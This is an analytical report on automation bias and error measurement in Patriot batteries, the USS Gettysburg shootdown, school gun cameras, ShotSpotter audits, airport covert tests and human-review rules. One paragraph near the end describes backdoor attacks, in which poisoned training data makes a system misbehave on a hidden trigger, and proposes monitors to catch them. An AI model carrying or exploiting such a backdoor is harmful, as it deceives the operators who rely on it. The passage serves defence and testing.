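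Friend-or-foe equipment sends a coded radio query that friendly aircraft should answer automatically. The board found that this equipment performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and that batteries often lacked good links to other radars. Patriot crews therefore had little independent evidence to check the software against.

Hawley had warned about Patriot's automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper, so he has some stake in showing that he was right. The Defense Science Board supports his main points. It found that the operating protocol was largely automatic and that operators were trained to trust the software, though it cautioned that there was often too little data to establish exact causes.

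Turning off Patriot's automation would not have fully solved the problem. An Army briefing recommended operating the system manually, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). Yet Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened its assigned areas, and none of them caused damage or deaths. People may be too slow to engage ballistic missiles, especially in a large attack, and Hawley accepts that distrusting the automation could be dangerous in such cases. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission. No more ballistic missiles came, so this restriction was never tested against one.

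### The USS Gettysburg

On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 that was about to land on the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. Both aviators ejected and survived. A second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind another F/A-18. The cruiser's crew mistook the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles after the Houthi movement in Yemen had fired drones and missiles at the strike group.

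The Navy's findings go beyond people obeying a computer. Military Times' *Navy releases catastrophic findings involving USS Harry S Truman* (2025) lists the Navy's stated causes as too little training with the rest of the strike group, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser Gettysburg and poor cohesion across the group. Gettysburg had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days.

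Equipment failures removed much of the evidence that could have corrected the mistake. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the data link with other units kept failing, and a helicopter landing had required the ship to reduce its radar coverage until shortly before the engagement. A surveillance aircraft overhead also had radar problems. The ship's friend-or-foe system was not working, and the sailors on watch did not know this.

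That last failure is a problem of reliance, because the meaning of a missing reply depends on whether the equipment works. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a healthy system gets no reply from 2% of friendly aircraft and never gets one from a missile. A missing reply is then 50 times as probable for a missile as for a friendly aircraft. If a fault raises the 2% to 60%, the ratio falls to about 1.7, and a missing reply becomes very weak evidence of a missile. A crew unaware of the fault would have no reason to give it less weight.

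Investigators still held the captain responsible. They concluded that his decision to shoot was wrong given all the information available to him, although he had "low situational awareness" and his team could not help him regain it. They also reported that the crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. One Navy officer told reporters that the friend-or-foe software problem also affected other ships, and another said that the Navy had since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in the ships' combat system.

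### Gun cameras in three schools

On 20 October 2025 a gun detector made by the US company Omnilert flagged a student, Taki Allen, who was holding an empty bag of Doritos outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. Dirks reports in *One Incident Shows How AI Still Isn’t the Perfect Solution* that the school district's security staff reviewed the alert, saw no weapon and cancelled it. The principal did not know about the cancellation and asked the school's police officer to step in, and the officer called the local police. By Allen's account, about eight police cars arrived, and officers pointed a gun at him before handcuffing and searching him.

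The human check worked, but its result did not reach the principal before she acted. Kenwood is therefore a weak example of automation bias. She believed the gun alert was still open, and acting on it was defensible given the harm that could come from ignoring a real one. The obvious fix is to send every cancellation to everyone who received the alert, and to have the police confirm the alert's status before they approach anyone.

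The next month, a false Omnilert alert led to students being relocated at Parkville High School, according to an entry linked from AI Incident Database's *Incident 1250*. Staff in these two cases showed no sign of alarm fatigue, possibly because reviewers normally remove most false alerts, so the few that reach a school still seem serious. These public mistakes could make later alerts seem less serious, but two incidents are too few to show whether they did.

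Omnilert software had made the opposite error on 22 January 2025 at Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee, when it missed the pistol of a student who shot another student dead and then killed himself. District officials said the software did not detect the pistol because of where the student was in relation to the school's cameras, though it later reacted to the guns of arriving police officers. No reviewer could have corrected the miss, because there was no alert to review. Lowering the alert threshold might not have helped either if the cameras had no usable view of the gun.

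### Do the remedies work?

Some experiments suggest that showing operators how uncertain a system is helps them decide when to trust it. In 2006 John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter tested a decision aid for aircraft icing on 30 instructor pilots in a simulator. Pilots who saw a continuously updated estimate of the aid's confidence were better at rejecting its wrong advice and stalled less often. Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues found in 2020 that confidence scores helped people judge when to follow a model but did not make their final decisions more accurate, perhaps because the participants had too little knowledge that the model lacked.

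The displayed confidence also has to be accurate. Image classifiers can report high confidence under heavy cloud even when most of their answers are wrong, so an operator who has learned to follow high scores would keep trusting them in conditions where they are unreliable. A plain warning that the conditions are unfamiliar might be safer for that operator than a percentage.

Gagan Bansal and colleagues reported in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's answer whether or not it was correct. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo on military software by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, recommends keeping readable records of a system's reasoning so that its outputs can be explained and audited. The case for such records is stronger for auditors than for operators, because an auditor has time to check the stated reasoning against the original data, while an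 operator in the middle of an attack may be persuaded by it without checking.

Training on failures helps, but only partly. In a 2008 experiment by Elin Bahner and colleagues, people who had seen an automated aid give wrong diagnoses during training checked it more carefully afterwards, but some still followed it when it was wrong. The Army has added incidents like those of 2003 to Patriot training and now teaches crews to question the system's classifications. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar errors still occurred in tests, particularly when events did not follow the script. He also argued that soldiers moved on from the job before they became expert at it, a problem that a better course would not fix.

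Extra time helps only if people use it to think. Zana Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that people relied less on wrong AI advice when the software made them stop and think, for example by requiring them to give their own answer before seeing the AI's. Participants liked these designs less than simpler ones, so operators in a busy control room might well switch them off.

Staying vigilant is also difficult. The general who commissioned Hawley's study described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Having two minutes instead of one would help a crew that has another sensor to consult and knows how to question the first one. The standby order of 2003 created a pause, but the officer who ended it did not realise, or did not remember, that the system would fire by itself.

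## Testing and review that catch errors

The error rates of many systems in daily use are unknown, so nobody can tell whether operators trust them too much or too little. Their logs record alerts but not missed events, and an alert usually counts as correct until somebody disproves it. In gunshot detection, one audit put accuracy above 97%, while another found that only 8% to 20% of alerts matched confirmed shootings.

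### Gunshots that nobody can confirm

ShotSpotter, made by the US company SoundThinking, uses sensors spread across a neighbourhood to detect gunfire. When several of them pick up a bang, software calculates where it came from and whether it resembles a shot. A company employee then listens to the recording and either dismisses it or alerts the police, normally within 60 seconds.

Edgeworth Analytics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy* (2022), which ShotSpotter commissioned, covers about 672,000 alerts from 2019 to 2021. It puts accuracy at 97.69% and the share of false alerts at 0.36%. An error counted only if a police force reported it and ShotSpotter's review agreed. Edgeworth checked whether forces that seldom report errors had inflated the result, and found that leaving them out lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. But that check can't reveal errors that no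 force was able to report. Officers who find an empty street don't know whether somebody fired a gun and left or set off a firework, so they have no error to report and the alert counts as correct.

The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) examined what officers found after ShotSpotter alerts. Of 50,176 alerts over 17 months, 41,830 had a recorded outcome, and 4,556 of those pointed to a gun-related crime (10.9% of alerts with an outcome, or 9.1% of all alerts). SoundThinking replies in *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* that an alert is itself digital evidence that gunfire occurred.

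The reply is circular, because it uses the system's output to prove the system right. Still, the company has a point that a shooting may leave nothing for officers to find. If evidence turns up only after real shootings, then:

share of alerts that are real = share of alerts with evidence / share of real shootings after which police find evidence

Chicago's officers found evidence after 10.9% of alerts. If they find evidence after half of all real shootings, about 22% of the alerts were real. If they find it after one in eight, about 87% were. For nearly every alert to be real, as the vendor's figures imply, officers would have to find no evidence after about 89% of real shootings. Nobody has published how often Chicago's officers find evidence after real shootings, so the 10.9% doesn't show whether the system is accurate.

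New York's figures leave a similar gap. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight* (2024) divides the 940 alerts of June 2023 into 122 confirmed shootings, 47 unfounded alerts and 771 that officers could not confirm either way. The positive predictive value was therefore between 13% and 95%. The unfounded alerts alone were 5% of the total, about 14 times the false alert rate in the vendor's audit, though the two rates cover different years and cities. Officers spent about 427 hours that month on alerts they did not confirm.

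The city's contract measured something else:

performance = alerts / (alerts + known misses)

A false alert adds one to both the top and the bottom of this fraction, so it raises the score. In February 2022, Manhattan had 105 alerts and 30 known misses, for a score of 78% against a target of 90%. Another 165 false alerts would have raised the score to exactly 90%. There is no evidence that the company padded its alerts, but the contract would have rewarded it for doing so.

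The known misses are a minimum, because they include only shootings that a caller or a patrol reported. The Chicago report cites a Brookings Institution estimate that only 12.4% of gunfire in Washington, DC, led to an emergency call. That estimate relied on ShotSpotter data, so any false alerts in the data would have counted as unreported shootings.

Installing the sensors may also change how often people call. *ShotSpotter Fails on Its Own Claims* (2026), from the University of Michigan's Ford School, describes a 2026 study of Detroit in which gunshot-related emergency calls fell by 42.1% after the system arrived, then began to rise again the following year. If residents stop calling because they expect the sensors to alert police, the city loses its main independent record of the gunshots the system misses. The paper argues against renewing Detroit's contract, and it treats alerts without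 evidence as false positives, although the data do not establish that they are. Only two of nearly 6,000 alerts in Detroit led to an arrest, and the study found no meaningful effect on response times. In New York, however, police reached ShotSpotter alerts an average of 1 minute 38 seconds faster than emergency calls about outdoor gunfire in June 2023.

A city could resolve much of the uncertainty about a gunshot detector's accuracy by testing it. Officers could safely fire rounds at recorded times and places to measure how many shots it misses, and compare a random sample of its alerts with camera footage to estimate how many are false.

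### Tests with known answers

The National Physical Laboratory could measure how often police face recognition missed people because it knew when each of its 401 volunteers walked past a camera. Covert tests use the same method at a checkpoint whose staff don't know they are being tested.

In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover testers from the US Department of Homeland Security got past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. Once, the metal detector sounded, but the officer who then searched the tester missed a fake explosive taped to his back. In a test of the metal detector alone, that alarm would have counted as a success.

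The department ran another round in 2017 and classified the findings. Security Sales & Integration's *TSA Fails Deplorably in Latest Undercover Airport Security Tests* reports that a source told ABC News a failure rate of 80% was "in the ballpark". The source also said the testers were secretaries and administrative workers, not security experts. One anonymous person's rough answer is weak evidence of improvement, especially if the two rounds used different items or methods.

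Later results are secret too. *Aviation Security* (2019), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, omits the detection rates for 2016 and 2017 because the department had classified them. Secrecy makes sense if publishing the rates would help an attacker, but it leaves the public with figures about ten years old.

Covert tests can also go wrong if screeners know they are being tested, because detection then looks better than it is. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs US airport screening, let local airport staff carry out some of its covert tests. GAO found that a test coordinator sometimes stood at the checkpoint, which may have warned the screeners.

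Finding a weakness achieves little if nobody fixes it. From 2015 onwards, TSA's inspectors submitted nine vulnerabilities to a new agency-wide process, but by September 2018 TSA had formally resolved none of them through it. After tests of checked baggage in 2014, John Roth, Inspector General of the Department of Homeland Security, reported that TSA had no process for identifying why equipment had failed a test. Without knowing the cause, nobody can tell whether to retrain the staff, change the threshold or replace the machine.

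Airports have a cheaper way to test X-ray screeners. Software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real bag, then reveals the fake after the screener decides. Covert tests are too few to score individual screeners, but this method can give each screener hundreds of trials. At one European airport, about 100 inserted images were enough to score a screener fairly reliably, and the scores predicted how screeners did in covert tests. The fakes also make targets more common, which may counter the tendency to miss rare ones. However, screeners who rated one sample of the fakes judged about a third to have visible flaws or show an unrealistic scenario. A screener who learns to spot the flaws will score better on fakes than on real weapons.

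A school could test whoever reviews its gun alerts by mixing staged clips into the queue. It would need a reliable way to stop a staged alert from reaching the police.

None of these methods covers new tactics that an opponent invents. Red teams, groups that play the attacker, try to find such tactics first. The eight Marines in DARPA's test played this role against a person detector. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) recommends that the US Air Force use red teams to find weaknesses, then train its systems to address those weaknesses and test the retrained systems.

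The same report describes backdoor attacks, which testing can miss. An opponent plants examples in the training data so that the system behaves normally until it meets a hidden trigger, perhaps a particular marking on a vehicle. Testers can't try every possible marking. The report suggests adding a monitor that looks for unusual drops in performance during use, and testing the monitor by planting a backdoor on purpose. Such a monitor might also help detect slower changes, such as dirt building up on a lens.

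### How little a clean test proves

The decal that never worked in 21 photographs could still have had a true success rate of about 13%. By the same formula, a system that passes n independent trials without failing could still have a failure rate close to 3 / n:

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

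One failure in 300 trials would raise the upper limit on the failure rate to about 1.6%, from 1.0% with no failures. The 2015 airport tests failed so often that 70 were enough to show a high failure rate. Even allowing for chance, 67 failures in 70 imply a true rate above about 88% for tests like those.

False positives are easier to test for than misses. In corridors where one scene in 100,000 contains a gun, a detector that finds 90% of guns must raise fewer than about 0.9 false alerts per 100,000 harmless scenes for most of its alerts to be correct. Showing that it meets this limit takes roughly 330,000 harmless scenes without a false alert, which a school's cameras can record during normal use. But showing that it misses fewer than 1% of guns takes 300 staged tests without a miss, and someone has to carry a gun past a camera in each test.

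The trials also have to be independent, so 300 clips cut from 30 walks by the same two actors provide much less evidence than 300 separate trials. The results apply only to the version tested. The National Academies report warns that even an update to a sensor's software can change the data that reach the classifier, so a buyer who accepts the update may need to repeat part of the test.

### Letting the system decline

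A system can avoid some errors by refusing to answer when its confidence is low. Two figures describe the result:

coverage = cases answered / all cases

risk = wrong answers / cases answered

Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 images and gets 100 wrong. Engineers sort its answers by confidence and let it answer only the top part of the list. The numbers are invented:

| Images answered | Wrong answers | Coverage | Risk |
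|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | 50% | 1.0% |
| 800 | 20 | 80% | 2.5% |
| 950 | 65 | 95% | 6.8% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100% | 10.0% |

The risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage. Here it rises steeply near full coverage because most of the errors are among the least confident answers. If confidence were unrelated to correctness, the curve would be flat at 10%, and declining to answer would create work without reducing the error rate. A curve measured in clear weather may not hold under heavy cloud, where Lehmann and colleagues' satellite image classifiers rarely declined to answer.

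Sending refused images to a person reduces errors only if the person classifies them more accurately than the classifier would have. At 80% coverage, the classifier labels 800 of 1,000 images and a person reviews the other 200. The classifier would have got 80 of those 200 wrong, or 40%. If the person gets 40 wrong, or 20%, total errors fall from 100 to 60. If the person also gets 40% wrong, perhaps because the images are too blurred for anyone to classify, the total stays at 100.

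For a rare target, risk can mislead just as plain accuracy can, so evaluators should calculate it separately for each type of error. The handling of refusals also matters, because if the gun detector's software treats "unsure" as "no alert", each refusal on a real gun becomes an unnoticed miss.

### Screening in stages

A second sensor can examine what the first one flags. If the two make independent errors, their rates multiply:

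hit rate = h₁ × h₂, false positive rate = f₁ × f₂

Suppose 100,000 people enter a stadium and ten carry guns. A walk-through scanner catches 90% of the guns and flags 4% of the people without guns, which is about the false alarm rate in New York's subway trial. An X-ray machine then checks the contents of the flagged people's bags and pockets. It catches 90% of the guns that reach it and flags 1% of the harmless cases.

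| After | Guns flagged | Harmless people flagged | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner | 9 | 4,000 | 0.2% |
| Scanner and X-ray | 8 | 40 | 17% |

Guards now search 48 people by hand instead of about 4,000, but roughly one more gun is missed. The first stage should be permissive and the later ones strict, as in Qi and colleagues' gun camera.

### What makes human review real

The last stage is often review by a person. Whether the reviewer catches errors depends on the order of the work, the evidence and time available, and what happens after they reject a result.

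The reviewer should record a judgement before seeing the system's score or label, because experiments show that seeing a label shifts people's answers towards it. ShotSpotter's review may not work this way. The New York audit says the purpose of the review is to confirm or change the machine's classification, which suggests that the reviewer starts from that classification.

Additional evidence is more useful for catching errors than a second opinion on the same data. ShotSpotter's reviewer hears the recording and sees its waveform and the number of sensors that picked it up, but can't see the street. A police operator with a camera at the reported location could see that a sound like a gunshot came from a firework.

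An army can easily promise time for review, but providing it takes many reviewers. *Testing the Limits*, a legal commentary on military AI by Shoker and Dorsey, cites a rate of roughly 1,000 targets a day in the US campaign against Iran. If one person spent 30 minutes checking each target, a day's targets would take 500 hours, or about 42 people working twelve-hour shifts. An army with fewer reviewers has to slow down or check less.

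Finally, when a reviewer rejects an alert, the response has to stop. At Kenwood High School, reviewers cancelled the gun alert, but armed officers came anyway. A system that fires by default, as Patriot does in automatic mode, is worse. A system that waits for approval is safer where a delay does little harm, as with an arrest, but it may be useless against a missile that arrives in a minute.

An organisation can check whether its reviewers catch errors by planting known errors among the cases and counting how many the reviewers reject. Approval rates alone are not enough, because a reviewer who approves 99% of ordinary cases may be checking them carefully or approving them without checking.

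### What the rules require

Detroit has the strictest rule on evidence. Under the 2024 settlement of Robert Williams's lawsuit, a face match alone can't justify a line-up. As Eurasia Review explains, a match plus a line-up based on it can't justify seeking an arrest warrant either. Detectives need independent, reliable evidence and a supervisor's review. This addresses the problem of a witness picking out a lookalike. The article proposes that any force could test a case by deleting the algorithm's suggestion from the file and seeing what still connects the person to the crime.

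Under Western Australia's policy, a live facial recognition alert alone gives officers no grounds to arrest anyone or use other police powers, and an officer has to confirm the match before intervening. This prevents an automatic response, but the officer may confirm the match just by comparing the same two faces again. An identity document would be better evidence, but it only helps if officers are willing to believe it.

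Once the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, Article 14 will forbid action on a remote biometric identification unless at least two competent people have separately verified it. If each reviewer independently approves 20% of false matches, both would approve only 4% of them. But the figure stays near 20% if the same resemblance fools both reviewers, and the article does not require them to have any evidence beyond the match. Article 14 also lets EU or national law exempt police and border agencies where requiring two reviewers would be disproportionate. A separate article restricts police use of live identification in public places and bars decisions with adverse legal effects based solely on the system's output.

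British regulators have focused on whether police forces test and document the systems they use. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) calls on all forces to test routinely for bias, and reports that Essex Police had paused live face recognition after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks. Essex had recorded only one false alert, which is too few to compare groups, so the pause does not contradict its good record.

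In August 2026 the regulator reported on audits of five police forces. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*, compliance was inconsistent, and better for live cameras than for searches of stored pictures. The forces needed clearer records of where pictures came from and better checks on accuracy. The policing inspectorate's report that November found similar gaps in training and auditing, and the findings of both reports are mainly about whether forces follow the written rules.

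A 2023 Pentagon directive requires the department's test office to evaluate autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons in realistic conditions, including possible enemy actions. It may not cover software that only suggests targets. Shoker and Dorsey argue that companies test their language models in calm, controlled settings that show little about how officers will use them under time pressure, and that the model, data, screen, crew and pace should be tested together. The shootdowns by Patriot batteries support that view, since a perfect test of the radar software would not have revealed how its crews behaved. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough.

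The Pentagon's centre for protecting civilians shrank from about 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year, according to a Pentagon report cited by Shoker and Dorsey. The Pentagon also says that an AI assistant cut the time needed to validate information about civilians near a target by 97% in an Army exercise. Nobody has independently verified this figure, and it measures only speed. To test whether the faster check still finds errors, an exercise could give some targets outdated labels, like the one on the school in Minab, and count how many the staff catch.
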